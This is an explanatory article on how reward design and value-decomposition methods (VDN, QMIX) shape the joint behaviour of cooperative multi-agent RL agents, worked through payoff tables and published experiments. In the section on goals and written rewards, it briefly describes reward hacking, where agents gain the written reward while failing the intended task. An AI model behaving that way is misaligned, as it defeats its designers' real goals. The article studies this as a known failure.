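# Reward design and the joint behaviour learned in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

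## How does a team of agents learn from one shared reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at the same time in the same environment, and all receive the same reward, called the team reward. Possible applications include self-driving cars, traffic signals, robot swarms and factory machines.

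The designer of a team of agents chooses the reward but doesn't directly choose the behaviour the agents learn from it. If they learn something useless, the obvious remedy is to change the reward by scaling it, clipping its extreme values, adding hints for partial progress, or dividing it among the agents. The effect of such a change depends on how the agents use the shared reward to learn which actions to take. Value decomposition, a widely used family of methods whose best-known members are VDN and QMIX, learns a score for each action of each agent.

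### The cooperative task

Researchers usually model the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains plainly. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ receives a private observation, adds it to its history $\tau_i$ of past observations and actions, and chooses an action $u_i$ based only on that history. The $n$ agents' actions form the joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and the team receives the reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$. An agent's policy maps its history to an action, and the agents' policies together form the joint policy.

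*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) presents a well-known test of this kind, built from the computer game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, and the team has to beat an army that the game's built-in program runs.

Rewards may come late, so the agents aim for a sum over time. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later terms: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The joint action value is the expected discounted sum that follows a given joint action in a given state:

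$$Q(s,\mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ \mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{u} \,\right]$$

The expectation also depends on what the team does afterwards. If the team plays optimally from the next step on, a controller with access to $Q$ for every joint action would only have to pick the joint action with the largest $Q$.

If each of $n$ agents has $m$ actions, a table with one entry per joint action needs $m^n$ entries for a single state. Two agents with three actions each need nine entries, and eight agents with six actions each need 1,679,616. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) uses the eight-agent example to show why nobody can try every combination. Private observations make the problem harder, because each agent must plan for every history it might have. Amato explains that finding the best joint policy over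 a fixed number of steps takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the same problem for one agent that sees the full state takes polynomial time.

### Training together, acting apart

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained two-player teams as a single agent that chose both players' actions. This consistently failed on fairly simple tasks, often with one player active and the other idle. They call this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrate it with football. Suppose the team reward is the number of goals and one of two players has become the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting.

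In the opposite approach, each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment keeps changing. An agent may also receive a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and credit its own last action instead. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which independent learners failed on an apparently trivial game with two agents and three actions each.

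Most current methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and every agent's history and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. The approach has never been formally defined, according to Amato, who counts training as centralised if it uses any information that the agents will lack when they act.

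VDN, short for value-decomposition networks, is the simplest such method. It approximates the joint action value by a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = Q_1(\tau_1,u_1) + Q_2(\tau_2,u_2) + \dots + Q_n(\tau_n,u_n)$$

$\boldsymbol{\tau}$ denotes all the agents' histories, and each $Q_i$ comes from a neural network that receives only agent $i$'s history. Training compares the sum of the $Q_i$ with the team reward and backpropagates the error to every agent's network, with no separate target for any individual agent's action. The individual terms therefore need not estimate any expected return, so "score" is a safer word for them than "value".

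Summing the agents' scores makes action selection easy. Each score depends on only one agent's action, so an agent that raises its own score raises the total, whatever the others do. If every agent takes its highest-scoring action, the team takes the same joint action that a central controller would pick by maximising the sum.

QMIX keeps this property and drops the sum. It feeds the scores into a second neural network, the mixing network, which computes

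$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s) = f_s\big(Q_1(\tau_1,u_1),\dots,Q_n(\tau_n,u_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The condition on the right means the team value never falls when one agent's score rises. Rashid and colleagues enforce it by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Other networks generate those weights from the true state, so the way the scores combine can differ between states. After training, the designer can discard the mixing network, since the agents need only their own scores to act.

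Two small games show what QMIX can represent that VDN cannot, and what neither can represent. Two agents each choose A or B. In the first game, the team gets 0 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. VDN adds one score per agent, so the two matching outcomes must have the same total as the two mixed ones, but here the totals are 8 and 2. QMIX can represent these payoffs because B is better than A for each agent whatever the other does. In the second game, the payoff for two As rises from 0 to 2. Each agent now does best by matching the other, so neither has a fixed ranking of its actions, and QMIX cannot represent the game either. Rashid and colleagues describe this as the method's limit, which arises when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

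The property that VDN and QMIX share has a name, Individual-Global-Max or IGM, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, introduced:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(\tau_1,u_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{u_n} Q_n(\tau_n,u_n)\Big)$$

IGM means that the agents' own best actions, taken together, form the best joint action under the learned team value. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that $Q_{tot}$ can have extra, tied maxima that the individual scores do not share, so it requires only that every combination of individual best actions be among the best joint actions. VDN and QMIX build in IGM only for the learned $Q_{tot}$, so if $Q_{tot}$ peaks in a different place from the true joint action value, the agents will agree on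 the wrong joint action.

### How the scores change during training

The agents play, and the algorithm stores each step in a memory. It then draws batches of stored steps and adjusts the networks to reduce a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \big(y - Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}',\mathbf{u}')$$

The target $y$ is the reward $r$ the team just received plus the discounted estimate of the best it can do from the next step. This target is "bootstrapped", meaning that one estimate is used to correct another. To keep training steady, the algorithm computes the second term with an older copy of the networks, which it updates from time to time. When a step ends the episode, there is no second term, so $y$ equals $r$.

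IGM reduces the computation needed to find the maximum in the target. With eight agents and six actions each, the algorithm compares 48 individual scores instead of 1.68 million joint values. The written reward enters training as $r$ in the target, so any change to it affects the agents' scores through the squared error.

To discover anything, the agents must sometimes depart from what currently looks best. The usual rule is epsilon-greedy exploration. Each agent, separately from the others, takes its highest-scoring action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a uniformly random one with probability $\varepsilon$. The random draw may land on the highest-scoring action as well, so with $m$ actions that action has probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m$ and each of the others $\varepsilon/m$. The agents' draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A joint action in which $k$ of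 the $n$ agents play their current favourite comes up with probability

$$\Big(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\Big)^{k}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\Big)^{n-k}.$$

These probabilities affect not only discovery but also how well $Q_{tot}$ fits each joint action. Tao and colleagues write the training loss as a sum over joint actions, with each squared error weighted by the probability of that joint action. The weights would not matter if $Q_{tot}$ could fit every joint action. When it cannot, because it has to be a sum or a monotonic mixture, it will fit the frequent joint actions well and the rare ones badly.

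### Two hunters and a dangerous prey

Böhmer and colleagues describe two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Together they can catch it, but a hunter who attacks alone gets hurt. Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *UneVEn*, turn a similar story into a game in which each of two agents can move left, move right or try to catch. Stripped down to a single step, it becomes the two-hunter game. The team receives $R$ if both choose Catch, $-p$ if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The amount $p$ is the miscoordination penalty. With $R = 8$ and $p = 12$ the team rewards are these:

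| | Hunter 2: Catch | Hunter 2: Left | Hunter 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Catch** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Hunter 1: Left** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Right** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants (Catch, Catch), which has the largest reward in the table, 8. There is only one step and nothing is hidden, so the joint action value equals the reward and the discount has no effect.

Still, the hunters can get stuck at any of the four zeros. If neither hunter attacks, a hunter who switches to Catch alone turns 0 into −12. Each zero is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no agent can improve the result by changing only its own action. (Catch, Catch) is also a Nash equilibrium and has a much higher reward, but to get there from a zero both hunters have to switch at once.

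Exploration seldom makes that happen. When both hunters act entirely at random ($\varepsilon = 1$), they attack together in one round out of nine, and one attacks alone in four out of nine. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and both currently favour Left, each tries Catch with probability 1/30. On average, they then attack together in one round out of 900, and one attacks alone in 58 out of 900. A hunter that tries Catch therefore nearly always receives the penalty.

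This can lead to relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent rejects its part of the best joint action because that action does badly on average over the partner's actions. For Hunter 1, Catch leads to one good outcome and two terrible ones, while Left leads to one terrible outcome and two harmless ones. A hunter who averages over each row, ignoring what the partner could learn to do, has reason to avoid Catch.

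The failure can occur without a severe penalty. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016), which traces the term to work by Wiegand in 2004, describes a game with no negative rewards. The best joint action gives a reward of 10, but an agent that plays its part in it earns 0 if its partner chooses either of the two other actions, so that part averages 3.33. Another action gives 0, 6 or 7, depending on the partner, and averages 4.33, so agents that go by averages drift towards the joint action that gives 7. The paper adds that the failure needs at least three actions per agent, which is why the hunters have two ways of not attacking. It also distinguishes the failure from the confusion that arises when two joint actions are equally good and each agent aims at a different one. That confusion does not explain the hunters' failure, because only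 one joint action gives them 8.

Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on a game with these payoffs for 20,000 steps of fully random exploration, so that neither method lacked data on the joint catch. With both methods, the agents' highest-scoring actions combined into a joint action worth 0. One can calculate these scores by hand from the squared error and the form of $Q_{tot}$.

### The goal, the written reward and the learned behaviour

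When a team misbehaves, it helps to ask whether the written reward fails to capture the designer's goal or the learned behaviour fails to match the written reward. Here, the goal is for the hunters to catch the animal without getting hurt. The written reward is the nine numbers in the table, and the learned behaviour is the pair of actions with the highest scores after training.

Other writers make similar distinctions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one symbol for the designer's true preferences and another for the proxy reward that the agent optimises, because real preferences are hard to specify exactly. According to Analytics India Magazine, a DeepMind team distinguishes between the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour").

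In the experiment by Son and colleagues, the reward matched the goal, but the learners still failed to reach it. Learners can also succeed at maximising a reward that doesn't match the goal. Suppose a designer who wants the hunters to attack replaces the −12 for a lone attempt with +9. The best entries in the table are now lone attacks, so a learner that finds one has solved the game as written. This is reward hacking, which means gaining more of the written reward while doing worse at the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) stresses that the agent in such cases often optimises its objective exactly as specified. Better optimisation would not help there, although it is what the team lacks in the original game. Some changes to the reward, such as potential-based shaping, are meant to help the learner without changing the best policy.

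A bad reward and a failure to learn from a good one can produce the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives a single-agent example from a small teaching task that contains pits. With a reward of +5 for falling into a pit, the agent learned to seek the pit, although the best policy under that reward was to avoid it; the agent had not learned well enough. With +20, above a threshold of about 7.8, falling into the nearest pit was the best policy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. The +5 case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. The error could be corrected because the task was small enough to compute the best policy under each reward and compare it with what the agent did. In the two-hunter game, the same check only requires finding the largest number in the table. With eight agents and more than a million joint actions, there is no table to inspect, and a team that never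 attacks may have a bad reward or may have failed to learn from a good one.

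## Why can the learner choose the wrong joint action when the reward is right?

VDN and QMIX both learn to leave the animal alone in the two-hunter game because neither can reproduce the reward table exactly. Training finds the closest fit it can, and that fit may give the highest value to the wrong joint action.

### Fitting a sum to a table

Suppose both hunters act uniformly at random, so that all nine joint actions turn up equally often in the training data. Write $y(a,b)$ for the team reward when Hunter 1 plays $a$ and Hunter 2 plays $b$. VDN looks for the scores that minimise

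$$\sum_{a,b}\big(Q_1(a)+Q_2(b)-y(a,b)\big)^2 .$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For $Q_1(a)$ this means that the errors along row $a$ cancel out, and for $Q_2(b)$ that the errors down column $b$ do. Hence

$$Q_1(a)=\bar y(a,\cdot)-\bar Q_2,\qquad Q_2(b)=\bar y(\cdot,b)-\bar Q_1,$$

where $\bar y(a,\cdot)$ is the mean of row $a$, $\bar y(\cdot,b)$ the mean of column $b$, and $\bar Q_i$ the mean of agent $i$'s scores. Averaging the left-hand equation over all rows shows that $\bar Q_1+\bar Q_2$ equals the grand mean $\bar y$ of the table. Adding the two equations then gives

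$$Q_{tot}(a,b)=\bar y(a,\cdot)+\bar y(\cdot,b)-\bar y .$$

VDN's value for a joint action is the row mean plus the column mean minus the grand mean. The hunters' separate scores are not unique, because adding 5 to all of Hunter 1's scores and subtracting 5 from all of Hunter 2's leaves every total unchanged. This shift doesn't change which action scores highest for either hunter.

With $R=8$ and $p=12$, the Catch row averages $(8-12-12)/3=-16/3$, and the Left and Right rows average $(-12+0+0)/3=-4$. The grand mean is $-40/9$. VDN therefore learns this table:

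| | Hunter 2: Catch | Hunter 2: Left | Hunter 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Catch** | −6.22 | −4.89 | −4.89 |
| **Hunter 1: Left** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| **Hunter 1: Right** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |

The best joint action now has the lowest score. These scores already have the smallest possible squared error on these data, so longer training or more random play won't help. Each hunter in effect compares row averages, and the 8 is only one of three values in one of those averages.

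The same thing happens with more agents and uneven data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, solved the least-squares problem for any number of agents, assuming that each agent chooses its action independently of the others and has some chance of taking each action. An agent's score for an action is then the average training target when it takes that action, minus $(n-1)/n$ times the overall average, plus an offset that cancels out across the team. They call this an implicit counterfactual credit assignment, since it compares an agent's action with what the team gets on average. This can be a sensible way to share credit, but the average depends on what the partners happened to do in the data, and a hunter needs to know what Catch is worth when the partner joins in. Hidden information doesn't cause this problem,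 because the theorem assumes that every agent can work out the true state from its own observation.

Larger teams make the averages more misleading. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini et al., 2019) uses a game for six agents with three actions each. The team earns 6 if all six choose the first action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. When every agent chooses at random, all five partners join an agent that picks the first action once in 243 tries on average, so the action averages 0.025, against 0.395 for either alternative. Put into the formula, these averages give the best joint action a value of −1.21, although the game has no negative rewards. Castellini and colleagues trained small networks on 100,000 uniformly random joint actions, and the VDN-style sum failed to rank the best joint action correctly. Of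 the architectures they tried on this game, only one ranked it correctly, and it used a separate score for every pair of agents.

### How often the partner has to attack

Random play is only the starting point, since the hunters gradually favour whatever scores well. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner chooses Catch. A hunter who attacks then averages $qR-(1-q)p$. One who doesn't attack averages $-qp$, because the partner sometimes attacks alone. The hunter prefers Catch when the difference is positive:

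$$Rq>p(1-2q).$$

If the partner attacks at least half the time, no penalty is large enough to stop the hunter attacking. Below one half, the largest tolerable penalty rises steeply with $q$. In the appendix to UneVEn, Gupta and colleagues carry out the same analysis and report that VDN goes wrong when $p$ exceeds $R$ for $q=1/3$, $1.5R$ for $q=3/8$, and $3R$ for $q=3/7$. Their game continues if neither agent attacks, which adds a term for future rewards. The more reward the agents expect later, the better moving about looks, and the smaller the penalty that causes the failure.

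With $R=8$ and $p=12$, Catch scores above Left only if the partner attacks more than three times in eight, and a random partner attacks slightly less often, once in three. The gap grows quickly because once Catch scores below Left, each hunter chooses it less often, which lowers $q$ for the other. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a partner who favours Left attacks with probability 1/30, and a hunter will then prefer Catch only if $p$ is below $R/28$, or about 0.29 when $R$ is 8. Yet if both hunters already favoured Catch at the same $\varepsilon$, each would attack 93% of the time and both would continue to favour it. The same reward table can thus support more than one lasting pattern of behaviour. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) worked this out in general for epsilon-greedy data in *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

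In practice, VDN failed at much smaller penalties. Gupta and colleagues put eight predators and three prey on a 10 × 10 grid. To capture a prey, three predators next to it must use the capture action at the same time, which earns the team 1. If only one or two try, the team loses $p$. With no penalty, VDN and QMIX both learned the task. VDN also learned it at $p=0.004$, but both methods failed at 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. Gupta and colleagues don't list QMIX among the methods that solved the 0.004 version. In the two-agent analysis, the limit for random play is $p=R$, which is 125 to 250 times the penalty at which VDN began to fail.

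Gupta and colleagues give four reasons why the thresholds don't carry over to the grid task. That task needs three agents instead of two, and each has more actions to explore. An agent can also attempt a capture when no other agent is near, which is bound to fail. A capture attempt doesn't end the episode, so errors in the estimated future rewards have more influence. They add that random sampling can make the partner's attack rate look higher or lower than it is.

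The numbers of agents and actions alone account for much of the gap. Suppose three hunters stand around the animal, all three must attack, and each of the other two attacks independently with probability $q$. Repeating the calculation above gives the condition $Rq^2>p(1-2q)$. With six actions and random play, $q=1/6$ and the limit on $p$ is $R/24$, or about $0.042R$. Exploration in the experiments fell from $\varepsilon=1$ to $0.05$. If the partners have come to favour other actions by the time $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, then $q=1/12$ and the limit is about $0.008R$. This calculation leaves out movement and future rewards, so its closeness to the observed figure should be given little weight. It does show that a penalty of under 1% of the prize can be enough to discourage attacking, even when the network is working normally. A designer who sets a penalty using the two-agent formula could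 be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

### What monotonic mixing adds

QMIX's mixing network can combine the agents' scores nonlinearly, so it can represent many tables that VDN distorts. But it still requires each agent to have one ranking of its actions that holds whatever the partner does. In the two-hunter game, no such ranking exists. If Hunter 1 scores Catch above Left, the network must assign (Catch, Left) a value at least as high as (Left, Left), but their rewards are −12 and 0. If Hunter 1 scores Left above Catch, the network must assign (Left, Catch) a value at least as high as (Catch, Catch), but their rewards are −12 and 8.

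So QMIX can only approximate the payoffs, and there are two natural ways to do it. Where a monotonic function can't put entries in their true order, its best fit gives them a common value, which under squared error is their average. If both hunters rank Catch last, the joint catch and the four lone attacks share a value of −8 and the four zeros fit exactly, for a total squared error of 320 over the nine entries. If both rank Catch first, the joint catch gets its true value of 8 and the other eight entries share a value of −6, for a total of 288.

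The compromise that makes the hunters attack is therefore the better fit for penalties up to about 1.7 times $R$. QMIX still learned the wrong fit when Son and colleagues trained it on this table with purely random play, because the two fits lie in separate valleys of the error. Once both hunters rank Catch last, a small change in the scores doesn't change the ranking, and no mixture with that ranking has an error below 320. Gradient descent moves in small downhill steps, so it can't cross from one valley to the other. The poor row average of Catch early in training probably decides which valley QMIX enters. When exploration fades, the error of the wrong fit also falls, because the joint catch rarely appears in the data.

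In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues ran QMIX with epsilon-greedy exploration on the two-hunter table, setting both $R$ and $p$ to 12. The agents scored Catch at about −5 and the other two actions at 0.1. QMIX valued the joint catch at −12.0, although the reward for that joint action is +12.

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, is harder still, because a safe action lures the agents away from two better outcomes:

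| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Under random play, Agent 1's actions a, b and c average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and c also has the best average for Agent 2. VDN's least-squares fit would therefore lead the pair to choose (c, c), which is worth 5. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained nine algorithms on this game, 30 times each. Each episode had 25 rounds, so a perfect team would earn 275. Two algorithms that choose both agents' actions as a single decision consistently reached 275, so the game isn't hard for a central controller. VDN earned at most 150, or 6 per round, and in its best run it valued (a, a) at −8.95 instead of 11.

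A few outlying QMIX runs did reach 275. The values learned in the best of them show the compromise. QMIX valued (a, a) at 11.10, close to the truth. It gave all five joint actions that involve b the same value, −9.54, close to their average true reward of −9.4. It valued the other three between 1.59 and 1.73, against a true average of 1.67. The agents played the game perfectly even though QMIX badly undervalued (b, b), whose true reward is 7. Bhustali and colleagues attribute such successes to coincidence, and a designer can't rely on them because most runs fail.

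### How an error spreads to earlier choices

In a game of several steps, a wrong value for a difficult state also distorts the choices the team makes before reaching it. The training targets are bootstrapped, so an error at one step passes into the values of the states and actions that led to it.

In the small game that QMIX can represent and VDN can't, the team gets 0 if both agents choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 if they differ. On uniform data, VDN values two Bs at $4.5+4.5-2.5=6.5$, but the agents still correctly choose B. If the team can first choose between playing this game and accepting a sure 7, VDN takes the 7 because it values playing at 6.5, even though playing is worth 8. Inspecting only the agents' actions inside the game would not reveal this error.

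Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) ran an experiment of this form in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. One agent's opening move leads either to a safe state that always gives a reward of 7 or to a risky one that gives up to 8. The learners trained offline, from a fixed set of recorded play that contained every pattern of actions equally often. Over five runs, VDN undervalued the risky state and chose the safe one, while a monotonic mixer obtained the reward of 8. Mixing clearly helps in these small games, but it was less stable on a larger robot-control task, where the mixer's values grew exponentially until Lee and colleagues normalised them.

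The effect is larger for the hunters. The highest value in VDN's fitted table is −3.56, so a team choosing between tracking the animal and staying at home for a reward of 0 would stay at home. Even a team that never meant to attack should be indifferent between the two, since it could track the animal, leave it alone and get 0.

Repeated updates can also keep the values from settling. Wang and colleagues prove that value learning with a sum of scores may have no fixed point and may diverge without bound. Training on data from the team's current policy helps, but the convergence guarantee holds only near the optimal values, so it doesn't cover a team that starts out favouring the wrong joint action.

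### Repairing machines that back each other up

Inspection and maintenance planning is a practical example in which the agents can err by doing too much. Bhustali and colleagues start with a single decision about two failed components. Each agent can repair its own component, at cost $c_1$ or $c_2$, or do nothing. A system breakdown costs a much larger amount, $c_f$. A series system needs both components to work, while a parallel system needs only one. In the parallel system, the team should therefore repair only the component that is cheaper to fix.

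Their proposition is that VDN, fitted to all four joint actions equally, makes both agents repair in both systems. An agent's score for repairing exceeds its score for doing nothing by $c_f/2-c_i$, and this difference is identical in the series and parallel tables. With repair costs of 1 and 2 and a breakdown cost of 20, the numbers are:

| | Parallel: reward | Parallel: VDN's fit | Series: reward | Series: VDN's fit |
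|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −20 | −15 | −20 | −25 |
| Only Agent 1 repairs | −1 | −6 | −21 | −16 |
| Only Agent 2 repairs | −2 | −7 | −22 | −17 |
| Both repair | −3 | 2 | −3 | −8 |

In the parallel system, VDN predicts a profit from two repairs, although every entry in the table is a cost. Each repair does well on average because the partner may have done nothing, and VDN's sum of the agents' individual values can't represent that a second repair is pointless after the first.

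The proposition also covers QMIX, but its proof doesn't fully support it there. The proof shows that no monotonic function can reproduce the parallel table, because an agent that ranks repairing above doing nothing must do so whatever its partner does. This doesn't establish Bhustali and colleagues' claim that QMIX can't represent the best joint action. If Agent 1 ranks repairing first and Agent 2 ranks doing nothing first, the mixed value is highest at the best joint action. That fit has a large error elsewhere, since it must give the same value to the two outcomes in which Agent 1 does nothing, −20 and −2. Squared error on uniform data therefore favours two repairs. But this result comes from the fitting procedure, and other data could reverse it.

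The VDN result depends on the data in the same way. If the partner repairs with probability $q$, an agent prefers to repair only when $(1-q)c_f>c_i$. In the example, Agent 2 prefers to stop repairing once Agent 1 repairs more than 90% of the time, and a team that reaches the point where only Agent 1 repairs can stay there. If both agents nearly always repair, they could instead both stop and then both start again.

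The main experiments use four components that wear out over time. Each has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components do, so $k=4$ is a series system and $k=1$ a parallel one with plenty of redundancy. Repairs cost between 30 and 90 and inspections between 3 and 8, there is a small fixed charge of 4 for taking action, and a breakdown costs 750, three times the sum of the repair costs. Such systems are small enough for SARSOP, a planning program that controls all the components centrally, to find a nearly optimal policy for comparison. Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times. These are the expected costs of the best run:

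| | Parallel ($k=1$) | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Series ($k=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP (nearly optimal) | 50.41 | 138.59 | 303.93 | 747.54 |
| QMIX | 56.71 | 144.31 | 309.16 | 747.53 |
| VDN | 58.18 | 148.93 | 309.25 | 746.64 |
| Best simple maintenance rule | 70.19 | 159.32 | 358.51 | 913.03 |

In the series system, VDN and QMIX match the baseline, and VDN's small lead is within sampling error. In the parallel system, QMIX costs 12.5% more than the baseline and VDN costs 15.4% more. The average gap for the seven algorithms that make a separate decision for each component rises from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one, and VDN goes from the cheapest of the seven to the most expensive. These figures come from the best runs. VDN's worst run on the parallel system cost 65.85, about 31% above the baseline.

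The percentages exaggerate the trend somewhat, because a redundant system costs little to run and even a modest loss is a large share of the total. In absolute cost, VDN loses 7.8 in the parallel system but 10.3 at $k=2$, and QMIX loses between 5.2 and 6.3 in all three systems with any redundancy. The contrast between the series system and the others is better supported than a steady rise with redundancy. The baseline is also inexact, because SARSOP reached its 48-hour limit before its bounds met. Its lower bound for the parallel system is 43.67, so the true gap there could be wider.

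Value decomposition doesn't explain the whole gap either. The other five of the seven algorithms work differently, and they also fell further behind as redundancy increased. One of them gave every agent full information about all four components, and its costs were still 6.8% above the baseline, so splitting the decision among agents appears to raise costs in itself. Bhustali and colleagues also broke the extra cost down into repairs, inspections, fixed charges and breakdown risk. No single item accounted for it across algorithms, so the excessive repair that the one-step game would suggest doesn't fully explain it.

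Bhustali and colleagues halved the breakdown penalty, from 3 to 1.5 times the sum of the repair costs, and saw the same trend. They removed the fixed charge at the same time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the penalty. The one-step formula suggests why halving the penalty might change little. Under that formula, VDN selects repair for both agents whenever $c_f/2$ exceeds each repair cost. With the halved penalty, $c_f$ is 375, so $c_f/2$ is 187.5, still well above the highest repair cost of 90. Smaller systems with two or three components, tested with the original penalty and no fixed charge, followed the same trend.

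### Dropping the monotonic constraint

If the constraint on the mixing network causes the problem, one could remove it. But IGM would then no longer be guaranteed, because the agents' individually highest-valued actions might not form the joint action to which the network assigns the highest value. Methods such as QTRAN and Weighted QMIX address this by training an additional, unrestricted value function. Hu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) argue that this is unnecessary. They claim that, with nearly greedy exploration, ordinary training restores IGM by itself and leads the team to the best joint action.

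Their experiments on single-step games support the claim. They kept QMIX's architecture, let the mixing weights take any sign and used epsilon-greedy exploration. On the two-hunter table with $R=p=12$, the network reproduced all nine rewards to one decimal place. The agents scored Catch at 8.1 and 7.4 and everything else at about −4, so both attacked. This table is a milder test than the one with 8 and −12, because with $R=p$ the row averages are exactly tied under random play. The other game is tougher:

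| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that chooses C always receives 10, while one that chooses A averages only 7.3. QMIX settled on two Cs and valued the joint action worth 12 at 0.1. The unconstrained version again reproduced the table and chose the joint action worth 12. But Hu and colleagues report that the unconstrained version also fails when exploration is purely random, so nearly greedy play evidently makes a difference.

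The larger experiments cover three StarCraft battles and three football drills, with five runs of each. The unconstrained method did clearly better than QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX, another method with a more flexible mixture. But it also differed from standard QMIX in ways other than the constraint. It computed its targets from the joint actions the team took next, instead of from a maximum, and averaged targets computed over different numbers of steps. It also received a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which changes the reward. Hu and colleagues mention that more exploration had not helped QMIX in preliminary tests, but they report no run that removes only the constraint. This worry is smaller for the single-step tables, since there is no next step and the target is just the reward.

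The proof is another matter. Hu and colleagues replace epsilon-greedy exploration with a smooth rule, in which agents choose high-scoring actions with a probability that depends on a temperature $\tau$. The loss is

$$L_\tau(q)=\sum_{\mathbf u}\mu_\tau(\mathbf u\mid q)\,\big(y(\mathbf u)-Q_{tot}(\mathbf u;q)\big)^2,$$

where $q$ here stands for the list of all the agents' scores and $\mu_\tau$ for the probability of each joint action. They consider points where the loss is zero, meaning that $Q_{tot}$ matches every reward. At some of these points the agents' favourite actions don't form the best joint action. The theorem states that such points are unstable saddles: in at least one direction the loss curves downwards, so training slides away from them and comes to rest only where the favourites are right.

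That can't be correct for this loss. Every term is a probability times a square, so the loss is never negative, and a point where it equals zero is a global minimum. A smooth function can't curve downwards at its global minimum, because it would then take values below the minimum nearby. Working out the second derivatives gives the same answer. Every term that involves a change in the probabilities is multiplied by an error $y-Q_{tot}$, and all the errors are zero. What remains is

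$$\nabla^2 L_\tau=2\sum_{\mathbf u}\mu_\tau(\mathbf u\mid q)\,\nabla Q_{tot}\,\nabla Q_{tot}^{\top},$$

which is never negative in any direction. The theorem's formula instead has a negative curvature proportional to the reward the team is missing, $y(\mathbf u^*)-y(\mathbf g)$, where $\mathbf u^*$ is the best joint action and $\mathbf g$ the one the agents favour. Hu and colleagues say that this approximation can be shown, but they don't derive it, and no such term survives in the second derivatives.

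If each hunter scores Catch at 0 and the other actions at 1, and the mixing network turns two 0s into 8, a 0 and a 1 into −12, and two 1s into 0, all nine predictions are perfect. Yet both hunters prefer to stay away from the animal, even though the network correctly values the joint catch at 8. Since every error is zero, no gradient changes the scores, whatever the exploration rate. The smooth loss also differs from ordinary Q-learning because it differentiates through the probabilities with which agents choose actions, whereas ordinary Q-learning treats its stored data as fixed and adjusts only the predictions.

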